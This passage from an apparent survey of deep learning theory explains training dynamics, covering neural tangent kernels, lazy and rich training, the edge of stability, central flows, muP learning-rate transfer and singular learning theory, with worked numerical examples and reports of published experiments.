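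The order of learning comes from having more than one layer. With a single weight the equation is du/dt = s − u, and every feature reaches half strength at the same time. The paper also derives the equation for deeper networks, which for three layers is du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). Starting from a strength of 0.001, the times to half strength are:

| Layers of weights | Feature of strength 3 | Feature of strength 1 |
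|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 |

The delay, measured in training steps, levels off as linear networks get deeper. Saxe and colleagues predicted this and observed it when they trained networks of up to 100 layers on the MNIST digits, using the best learning rate for each depth.

Later work found the same bias toward strong, simple structure in many variants of these networks. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller initial weights, greater depth and noisier training steps all strengthen it. Deep linear networks have also roughly reproduced how children learn to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. But they can learn only tasks whose answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, which rules out nearly everything people use neural networks for.

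### Linearised networks and the neural tangent kernel

A different simplification keeps the non-linear steps and removes the interaction between weights. Take any network with one output, and let g(x) be the list of slopes of that output with respect to each weight, measured at the initial weights θ₀. The linearised network is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The linearised network is linear in the weights, but g(x) can depend on x in a complicated way. The similarity measure in Ren and Sutherland's formula is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). In a linearised network, this kernel stays constant during training, so the changes from all the training steps can be added up.

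Suppose there are n training examples and the error on example i is rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. With the loss ½Σrᵢ², gradient flow moves the weights at the rate −Σⱼ rⱼg(xⱼ). Taking the dot product with g(xᵢ) gives the resulting change in each error:

drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

The values of K for all pairs of examples form a square matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. The part of the error along that eigenvector therefore shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the other parts.

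As an example with two training examples, let K be 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two, and let the errors start at 3 and 1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The starting errors are 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1). By time 1, the coefficient of (1, 1) has fallen from 2 to 0.10 and that of (1, −1) from 1 to 0.37, leaving errors of 0.47 and −0.27. The network learns what the examples have in common sooner than what separates them. These rates don't depend on the correct outputs, because K depends only on the inputs, the architecture and the initial weights. In a deep linear network, the rates do depend on how the data relate inputs to outputs.

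Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that with suitably scaled random initial weights, the kernel of a fully connected network stops depending on the random draw and stays constant throughout training as the layers become infinitely wide. They tested the result on 512 MNIST digits with networks 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons wide. The target differed from the network's initial output by a single kernel component, so an infinitely wide network would approach it in a straight line and at a known rate. Wider networks matched this prediction more closely. Narrower networks learned faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

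In that experiment, the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108. An error along the first component would halve in about 15 units of time, and an error along the second in about 640. Jacot and colleagues suggest this difference in speed is why stopping training early can help, since the slow components often contain mostly noise.

### Predicting test error

The kernel also determines the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set, because a training step on xⱼ moves the output on x in proportion to K(x, xⱼ). Training a linearised network to convergence gives the same average prediction as kernel regression, an older statistical method that estimates the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs.

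Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, turned this into a short formula for test error. Over the whole distribution of inputs, the kernel has eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns that add up to any function the network might have to learn. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalue of pattern i and vᵢ the amount of it in the target function. For n training examples without noise, each pattern has a learnability ℓᵢ between 0 and 1:

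ℓᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ), with κ set so that Σℓᵢ = n

test error ≈ [n / (n − Σℓᵢ²)] × Σ(1 − ℓᵢ)²vᵢ²

Suppose a kernel has 100 patterns with eigenvalue 9, 200 with eigenvalue 1 and 100 with eigenvalue 1/9, and there are 200 training examples. Then κ is 1, and the learnabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The predicted test error is 0.03 if the target is a pattern with eigenvalue 9, 0.74 if its eigenvalue is 1, and 2.38 if its eigenvalue is 1/9. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1, so in the last case the trained network is predicted to do worse than that.

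The paper proves that the learnabilities can never add up to more than the number of training examples. No architecture can therefore make a linearised network good at everything, and raising one eigenvalue can only reduce the learnability of the other patterns. The error formula is less certain because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian random numbers. Experiments support this step, but nobody has proved it in general. The formula agreed well with experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each, using artificial data and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

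Simon, Dickens and colleagues also used the theory to predict how steeply the learned function changes, on average, as its input changes. This is a rough guide to how easily a small alteration to an input could upset the output. The predictions matched kernel regression, but the paper does not report testing them on trained networks. The researchers also suggest building a problem with both a desired function and a simpler, undesirable one, and asking which a kernel method would learn. A developer faces a similar question when a model could fit its training data in a good way or a bad way.

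In these formulas κ acts like a penalty on weak patterns, even when the developer has added none. Physicists at Harvard have studied a related effect in ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Europa Press reported in May 2026 that they found a few effective parameters can account for the random fluctuations in data with very many variables, and that these fluctuations can make learning more stable. One of the physicists, Cengiz Pehlevan, suggests that the same mechanism may keep large neural networks from merely memorising their data. This is still a conjecture, since ridge regression has no hidden layers.

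### Lazy and rich training

Training a linearised network changes how it combines its features (the quantities that its hidden layers compute from the input) but not the features themselves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime lazy and showed that it depends more on the scale of the model's output than on the network's width. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

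A model with one weight shows the reason. Let f = α(θ² − 1), where the weight θ starts at 1 and the target for f is 3. If the multiplier α is 30, θ only has to rise to 1.05, and the kernel, which is the square of f's slope, grows by 10 per cent. If α is 0.1, θ has to reach 5.57, and the kernel grows 31-fold. The straight-line approximation is therefore good when α is 30 but very poor when α is 0.1.

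Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network, adapting an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons supplied the correct outputs for two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" with 200 hidden neurons learned to match them. Each neuron computed a weighted sum of the two inputs, so its weights defined a direction in the plane, and then replaced negative results with zero (ReLU). With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions, which researchers call rich training. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

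The original experiment varied the size of the initial weights. With 20 student neurons, both regimes fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only the rich one recovered the teacher's directions. In a larger version, with 50 neurons and 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose with the initial weights until it reached that of the linearised model. The difference between the regimes matters for reliability because a developer could not have detected it from the training loss alone.

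Chizat and colleagues then compared lazy and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. A standard image network, VGG-11, scored 89.7 per cent on test images after ordinary training and 61.7 per cent after lazy training. For a ResNet, another common design, the scores were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the lazy networks trained slowly and fitted only 55 to 61 per cent of their own training images. Another group had reached 77.4 per cent with a linearised network designed to avoid slow training, which is still well below the scores from ordinary training.

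The infinitely wide networks that Jacot and colleagues solved are lazy because they divide their output by the square root of the width. A vanishing change in each of very many weights is then enough to fit the data, so the hidden features keep their random initial values. Dividing by the width instead makes the weights move further, so the features change even at infinite width. Scaling rules for large models build on this second scaling.

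A network that doesn't learn new features needs more data. If the answer depends on only one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input, a rich network can turn its neurons towards that direction, while a lazy one has to approximate the answer from random features. Lazy theory may be more useful for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite evidence, including Ren and Sutherland's, that language models stay close to the linearised regime during fine-tuning. The theory fits pretraining less well, since pretraining has to create the features.

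### Solvable models that learn features

In most recent work, researchers look for models that are non-linear in both data and weights yet simple enough to solve. One family uses multi-index targets, in which the correct output depends on the input only through a few hidden directions. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses gradient descent on such targets in a two-layer network and predicts thresholds between failing to learn the directions and learning them. These thresholds predict what the network will contain, which cannot be determined from the loss alone. One of the paper's tests uses a single neuron and a target equal to the square of the input's component along one direction. A run succeeds if the correlation between the learned and true directions exceeds ½, and the paper compares the success rate with the predicted threshold.

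Small networks can still be hard to analyse in full. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) points out that theorists understand training fairly well when the target is a single ReLU neuron. For targets with more than one neuron, earlier analyses either assumed that training started close to the solution or required a network of exponential width.

Replacing ReLU with squaring makes the mathematics easier. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) assumes Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction, fresh data at every step, and a target made of many squared features whose importance declines smoothly. Under these assumptions, the loss falls as a power of training time, much like the scaling laws measured in language models. The two-weight network suggests an explanation. The network learns each feature along its own S-shaped curve, and with many features of gradually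 declining strength, the separate drops in loss add up to a smooth decline, so the loss can fall smoothly even when the network learns particular features abruptly.

Other work studies attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. Standard attention gives each token a score, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Researchers often study it on in-context regression, where a prompt contains several pairs of numbers that follow a rule and the model must apply the rule to a new case.

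*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) assumes linear attention and small initial weights aligned with the main directions of the data. Training then only rescales the features along those fixed directions, each independently, as in Saxe and colleagues' solution. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) reduces the training of a linear attention model to a single equation for one number, the common size of its weight matrices. The predicted learning curves and power-law exponent closely matched simulations. This reduction required holding two sets of weights at a fixed size, because they otherwise grew sharply for a while and then recovered.

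*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) keeps the softmax but makes each attention score depend only on a token's position. It also replaces the original classification task with a regression task and assumes unlimited data. These simplifications make it possible to follow how the attention patterns develop under gradient flow.

Training can also be analyzed mathematically in very large networks. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that gradient flow exists and follows a unique path in an infinite version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The proof for ordinary attention requires a limit on the size of some initial weights, but the proof for a modified form of attention does not. Existence and uniqueness alone do not determine where the path leads. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled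 non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) goes further for networks that transform their input continuously instead of layer by layer, giving an exact solution for their training in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The paper calls the training of deeper networks on complex data an open challenge.

### From solvable models to language models

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use as a guide to larger atoms that they cannot solve exactly. The comparison is fair in that solved networks suggest what to look for in larger ones. Both show long plateaus, sudden learning and a preference for simple structure. But physicists know which laws larger atoms share with hydrogen, whereas the solvable networks each isolate a different mechanism, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework joins them.

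The formulas also require information that nobody has about language. Saxe and colleagues' solution requires the strength of every mode in the data, and the test-error formula requires the target function. Researchers choose that function in a solvable model, but nobody can write down the function that maps any request to a truthful and harmless answer. To predict with these formulas whether a language model will refuse dangerous requests, a developer would first have to express refusal in terms of modes or eigenfunctions, and the solved models provide no way to do that.

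Even with a known target, the test-error formula gives only an average, which can hide rare failures just as average accuracy can. An average error of 0.03 could come from a few large mistakes, and a malicious user would look for the inputs that cause them.

Gradient flow leaves out the learning rate as well. For the network f(x; θ) = θx, trained from θ = 0 on an input of 1 and a target of 3, gradient flow gives θ(t) = 3 − 3exp(−2t), which always converges to 3. Gradient descent on the same loss diverges if the learning rate is too high, so a developer could solve the flow exactly and still choose a learning rate that makes training fail.

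## Theory that sets step sizes and scales up training

A learning rate that is too high can ruin a training run, and one that is too low wastes compute on steps that achieve little. Researchers have developed two kinds of theory that help developers choose the rate. One explains how the curvature of the loss limits the learning rate. The other gives rules for finding a good learning rate on a small network and using it on a much larger one.

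### The stability threshold

Near a minimum, the loss along a single direction looks like a parabola. Let x be the distance from the bottom and S the curvature:

L(x) = ½Sx²

The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent takes x to

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size and S is the curvature. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature must be below 2/η, which is 100 when η = 0.02. At curvature 90 the factor is −0.8, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and after ten steps about a tenth of the distance remains. At curvature 110 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the distance is about six times as large.

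The loss of a network with many weights can curve differently in each direction, and the matrix of its second derivatives, called the Hessian, describes this curvature. If the loss is quadratic, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, with the eigenvalue as its curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If it exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, the weights diverge along the direction of greatest curvature, even if they converge along all the others.

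The conventional advice was therefore to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally at 1 divided by the sharpness. But a neural network's sharpness changes during training.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole dataset. Ordinary training computes each step from a small random sample, or batch, and this randomness would have made the measurements harder to interpret.

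Cohen, Kaur and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. After a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, which was 200 at their learning rate of 0.01. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. On a parabola the run would have diverged, but here the sharpness settled at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite going up and down over short ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

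They also tested whether the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. They trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at about 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

The same pattern appeared in a transformer trained on text, in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, and in eleven small image networks, each trained with two losses. Momentum, a common refinement, adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. With the standard version of momentum, the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

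Staying below the threshold is possible but takes many more training steps. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard network, with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, training would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329 steps. The researchers also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, as the conventional advice recommends, but this did worse than fixing it at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

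These results also limit where the exact solutions for gradient flow apply. Many of the networks followed gradient flow closely only until their sharpness reached 2/η. A few, including the transformer, did not follow it closely even before that.

### Why the oscillations stay bounded

The curvature of a real loss, unlike that of a parabola, varies from place to place. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that this variation, which appears in the third derivatives of the loss, stops training from diverging.

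Suppose the weights are swinging around a point w along the steepest direction u, and are currently at a distance x from it. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at w. The second produces the swings and changes sign when the weights cross to the other side. The third contains ∇S, which points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Because x² is positive on both sides, this term always has the same sign. Gradient descent subtracts it, so each swing also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and doubling the width of a swing quadruples this effect.

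Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step then changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. With η = 0.02, α = 50 and β = 10,000, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while x is tiny. Once the sharpness passes 100, the swings in x grow. When they reach 0.1, they lower the sharpness as fast as training raises it, and when they reach 0.2, the sharpness falls by 3 per step. After it drops below 100, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. With a change of variables, the continuous-time version of these equations becomes the model ecologists use for predator and prey populations.

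Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In tests on a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small two-layer transformer, the full version of their equations accurately predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the path. Some experiments with logistic loss needed a more general version of the equations.

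The analysis covers only the case where one eigenvalue has crossed the threshold. It also assumes that ordinary training raises the sharpness. Researchers do not yet fully understand why this happens in neural networks.

The theory also suggests why developers "warm up" a run by raising the learning rate gradually at the start. If the initial sharpness is far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before the third term can lower it. Small increases in the learning rate could instead lower the sharpness a little each time, so the network can eventually train at a high rate.

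### Central flows

Usually several eigenvalues reach the threshold, and the swings along their directions affect one another, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to follow each swing and calculated the average path instead. The average of x is zero, so the term that produces the swings disappears. The average of x², written σ², is positive, so the effect on sharpness remains:

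dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

This equation, the central flow, is gradient flow with a penalty on curvature. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, the sharpness stays constant only if σ² equals 2α/β. With the numbers above, σ² is 0.01, so a typical swing measures 0.1, the size at which the two effects cancelled out. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ².

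The swings also add σ²/η to the average loss, so in the example the measured training loss would average 0.5 higher than the loss at the averaged weights. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises. A run whose training loss jumps up and down may therefore be making steady progress.

The researchers tested central flows on six architectures. Three image networks (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) were trained on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence networks (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) learned to sort. The researchers used gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts its step size based on recent gradients. One version uses a single step size for the whole network, and the other uses a separate one for each weight.

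The weights generally stayed close to the central flow for the whole run, while their distance from ordinary gradient flow grew much larger. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. The paper shows the match mainly in plotted curves, so the accuracy is hard to quantify.

The approximation gets worse at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with non-smooth components such as ReLU. It is often less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, than for squared error. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, but the central flow never does, so developers could not use it to rule out such a failure. The theory also leaves out momentum and random batches. Calculating a central flow takes so much computation that Cohen, Damian and colleagues could do it only for small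 networks, though they expect the results to hold for larger ones.

Central flows are intended as a way to understand optimisers rather than as a practical training method. For instance, when the curvature penalty was removed from the flow for RMSProp, the weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and training was slower than with the original flow. For plain gradient descent, the penalty instead slows the fall in loss.

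The derivation of the central flow is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) describes a setting in which the flow emerges as a limit. The loss is a steep-sided valley plus a gentle slope along its floor, whose strength is set by a small number ε. The weights cross the valley at every step, the cycle in sharpness takes roughly 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes roughly 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these times are on the order of 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, far enough apart for averaging to make sense. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

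*Edge Flow* (2026) offers an alternative equation that tracks the size of the swings separately. It reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then settles, a pattern that the central flow averages out. In a test on a convolutional network, both equations followed the actual training run.

### Using a small network's learning rate on a large one

A laboratory can try dozens of learning rates on a small network but may be able to afford only one training run of its largest network. When networks are set up in the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so the rate that worked best on the small network is too high for the large one.

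A hidden neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random and about 1/√n in size, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum stays about the same size however large n is. During training, Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, moves each weight by roughly η per step, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For a single training example, the gradient of each weight is proportional to its input, so the changes all push the sum in the same direction instead of cancelling, and the sum moves by about ηn times the average size of an input.

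With a learning rate of 0.008 and a width of 256, the sum changes by 0.008 × 256, or about 2 times the average input. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 33 times the average input. The second network is 16 times wider, so dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.0005, restores the original change. In a real batch, the examples push the weights in partly different directions, which makes the changes smaller, but the part of the change they have in common still grows with the width.

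Using 0.0005 for the whole network would create a different problem. The weights that read the network's input would learn 16 times more slowly than in the small network, even though the number of terms in their sums depends on the data and does not grow with the width.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, solves this by giving each kind of layer its own scaling rule. Under Adam, the learning rate of the input weights stays constant as the network widens, while those of the hidden and output weights are divided by the factor by which the width grows. The output weights also start smaller, at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the width. These rules let every layer change its features as much as possible without the changes growing without bound in very wide networks, so training stays in the rich regime. The developer chooses one base rate, such as 0.008, and uses the rules to convert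 it for each layer. The best base rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested this on language models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to train one the size of BERT-large, with 350 million. The larger model beat the published results for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. They then used settings from a model with 40 million weights to train one with 6.7 billion. That model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining. The savings in compute are a stronger result than the improvements over published models, because other details of training may have differed and it is unclear from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from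 the learning rate.

The mathematics behind μP describes networks as their width goes to infinity. It implies that the best base learning rate eventually settles as width grows, but it doesn't show how soon. The method saves money only if the rate settles at widths far below the target, while the loss is still improving with width. If the rate and the loss settled at the same pace, a developer would have to tune a network almost as large as the final one. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the best rate settles early enough in the networks they tested.

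Simon and colleagues count this transfer of settings from small to large models as one way theory already supports practice. They want a mature theory to remove much of the remaining tuning.

### Depth and batch size

Scaling up a network can mean adding layers as well as width. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. If training changes all the layers in a compatible way, their effects on the total add up, so a network with 48 layers changes twice as much per step as one with 24. Dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers removes this effect, but a rule for width alone does not.

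Large runs also use larger batches. For plain gradient descent on random batches, practitioners usually multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. The reasoning is that four small steps from nearly the same point have about the same effect as one step four times as long, computed from all four batches together. If a learning rate of 0.02 works for batches of 256 examples, 0.08 should work for batches of 1,024.

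For Adam, the corresponding rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grows. Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size, which in small batches comes mostly from random noise. Making the batch four times as large halves the noise, so Adam divides by a number half as large, and the useful part of each step doubles even at the same learning rate. To match four of the old steps, the developer then doubles the rate, for example from 0.0005 to 0.001.

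Both rules assume that the gradient barely changes over the steps being combined, and they fail when the batch becomes too large. The stability threshold may be one reason. Raising the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.08 lowers the threshold for plain gradient descent from 100 to 25, and very large batches have little noise, so training with them behaves more like full-batch training.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If it sends each token to 2 of 64 experts, the average expert trains on only 1/32 of the batch. A learning rate that suits the layers shared by all tokens may not suit the experts, because their batches are smaller.

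No equally exact threshold exists for ordinary training with small batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness in such training doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone one they could calculate from the settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lower the sharpness.

### Disturbing training on purpose

Even a well-chosen learning rate does not protect a training run from faults in the data, hardware or code. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such faults to test how well training recovers. They trained simulated robots with four reinforcement learning algorithms, and GPT-2 language models with 124, 355 and 774 million weights.

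The study's standard tests introduced a disturbance 20 to 40 per cent of the way through a run. The disturbance might multiply the learning rate by ten for ten steps, add random noise to the weights, corrupt 5 per cent of the tokens or reverse the sign of 10 per cent of the gradients. A run counted as collapsed if its performance fell more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stayed there for 100 steps. The study used 4,400 runs, including undisturbed ones for comparison.

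On a parabola whose curvature is exactly at the threshold, a tenfold spike in the learning rate changes the factor 1 − ηS from −1 to −19, so ten steps multiply the error by about six trillion. In real training, the effects vary more. On a simulated running task, the algorithm PPO collapsed after one spike and never recovered, while two others, SAC and TD3, kept learning. All three had been earning similar rewards before the spike, so a developer could not have identified the fragile algorithm from its score. Zhang and colleagues also found that training often recovered from early disturbances, while late ones frequently caused permanent collapse.

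The researchers trained a separate model to summarise signals such as the loss and the gradients in a few numbers. In runs that collapsed, this summary drifted away from its normal range before performance fell. They found this by looking back from past collapses, and say that they are not predicting collapses. Another measure, the agreement between gradients from different batches, dropped sharply right after a disturbance, so it helps to diagnose faults but not to predict them.

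Two of their broader claims have weaker support. The first is that the most capable language models are especially fragile in training. Their evidence is reports of loss spikes in GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, and they did not disturb the training of any of these models themselves. The second is that randomness protects training in both reinforcement learning and language models. In reinforcement learning, they mean randomness in the choice of actions, but in language models they point to agreement between gradients, which is closer to a lack of randomness, so the two findings hardly support a single principle.

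### Stable training and the behaviour of the model

Neither the 2/η threshold nor μP prevents a run from converging to a model that behaves badly. If a developer replaced every refusal in a fine-tuning dataset with a helpful answer, neither derivation would change, and a learning rate that worked for the original dataset would probably work for the new one.

The learning rate has some influence on what a network learns, because it determines how sharp a region the weights can enter and therefore which solution they reach. Damian and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent performed better on test data at higher learning rates in a standard setting. But Cohen, Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how the curvature penalty affects learning, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues did not know whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any important way.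 Sharpness is a single number for the whole network, and two networks with the same sharpness can give different answers to the same question.

μP may still help indirectly. If small and large networks learn their features at similar rates, a small network should be a better guide to how a change in the training data will affect a large one. Yang and colleagues' results show that training settings carry over from small models to large ones. A developer would have to check separately whether a bias or a tendency to refuse does too.

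## Singular learning theory and calculating which data to train on

Several solutions may fit the training data equally well, and a suitable learning rate doesn't ensure that a network finds the one its developer wants. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which can be used to calculate how probable each solution is for an idealised learner. Researchers now also use the theory in reverse, to work out which training data would make one solution more likely than another. Among mathematical theories of training, it comes closest to letting developers design what a network learns.

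### The free energy of a solution

The idealised learner is Bayesian. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights, whereas a Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and revises all the probabilities as data arrive. Let φ(w) be the probability density of the setting w before any data, which statisticians call the prior. After n examples with average loss L(w), the density is proportional to

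exp(−nL(w)) φ(w)

This revised distribution is the posterior. The loss here is minus the log-probability of the correct output, as for language models.

A solution is a region of similar weights rather than a single point. Adding up the expression above over the whole region gives a number Z, and the region's free energy is F = −log Z. The lower the free energy, the more probability the region has. Watanabe showed that for large n,

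F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the best weights in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The first term charges the solution for its errors on every example. The second charges it for complexity and grows much more slowly. The formula leaves out a smaller term in log log n, and others that stay roughly constant as n grows, such as the effect of the prior.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets out the proof's conditions. The main one is that the logarithm of the ratio between the true probabilities and the model's must be analytic, meaning that a power series can represent it near every point. A network with ReLU units doesn't meet this condition as it stands, because its output has sharp corners.

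### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how much the weights around a solution can vary with little increase in loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε is halved.

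Compare two losses that each depend on two weights between −1 and 1. Both have a minimum of zero.

| Loss | Area with loss below 0.0001 | Area with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.000314 | 0.00000314 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.224 | 0.0316 | ½ |

The good weights for the first loss form a small disc around a single best point. The disc's area is πε, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100. The second loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its good weights form a cross, and dividing ε by 100 divides the area by only about 7. It would divide the area by exactly 10, the square root of 100, if the formula for the area didn't also contain a slowly changing logarithm.

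The second loss is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the two-weight network f(x) = abx when the feature it has to learn has strength zero. Statisticians call a model regular if, among other things, each setting of its d weights computes a different function. In a regular model, λ is always d/2. Neural networks are singular because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and their λ can be far below d/2.

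### When one solution overtakes another

Suppose solution A has λ = 3 and solution B has λ = 5, but A's loss is higher by 0.01. The free energy of A minus that of B is then 0.01n − 2 log n. A is more probable when this difference is negative, and the odds in its favor are then the exponential of the difference's absolute value.

| Examples | 0.01n | 2 log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 for A |
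| 1,457 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 121 to 1 for B |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | Over a million to 1 for B |

With little data, the learner uses the simpler solution even though it makes more errors. After about 1,460 examples, it switches to the more accurate solution, B. The timing of the switch depends on terms that the formula leaves out. For example, if the prior gave B an advantage of 3 in free energy, the switch would come at about 1,100 examples.

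Because the odds change exponentially, nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other over a fairly short stretch of training data. The average loss therefore stays near A's value and then drops to B's, while λ rises from 3 to 5. If two solutions have the same loss, there is no switch, and the one with the lower λ keeps gaining probability. With λ values of 3 and 5 and 1,000 examples, the odds in its favor are 1,000², or a million to one.

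Researchers expect something similar in networks trained by gradient descent, with the learning coefficient rising when the loss suddenly falls. Earlier experiments found this pattern in small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) and in small transformers. In a field called developmental interpretability, researchers measure quantities like the learning coefficient at many checkpoints to find out when internal structure forms.

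### Estimating the coefficient near trained weights

A real network has far too many weights for anyone to measure these volumes directly. Researchers instead start from the trained weights w*, let the weights wander nearby, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate of the local learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ [average L(w) − L(w*)]

and the wandering weights follow a density proportional to

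exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β sets how much a rise in loss lowers the density. The number γ works like a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*. Researchers usually sample weights from this density with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step.

A single direction with loss ½Sx² shows why the estimate works. Without the spring, x follows a bell curve with variance 1/(nβS), so the average rise in loss is ½S × 1/(nβS) = 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ regardless of the curvature S, so a steep direction contributes as much as a shallow one. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ contributes ¼, and one in which the loss doesn't change contributes nothing. Unlike sharpness, the learning coefficient reflects how many directions the data constrain.

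### Stages in reinforcement learning

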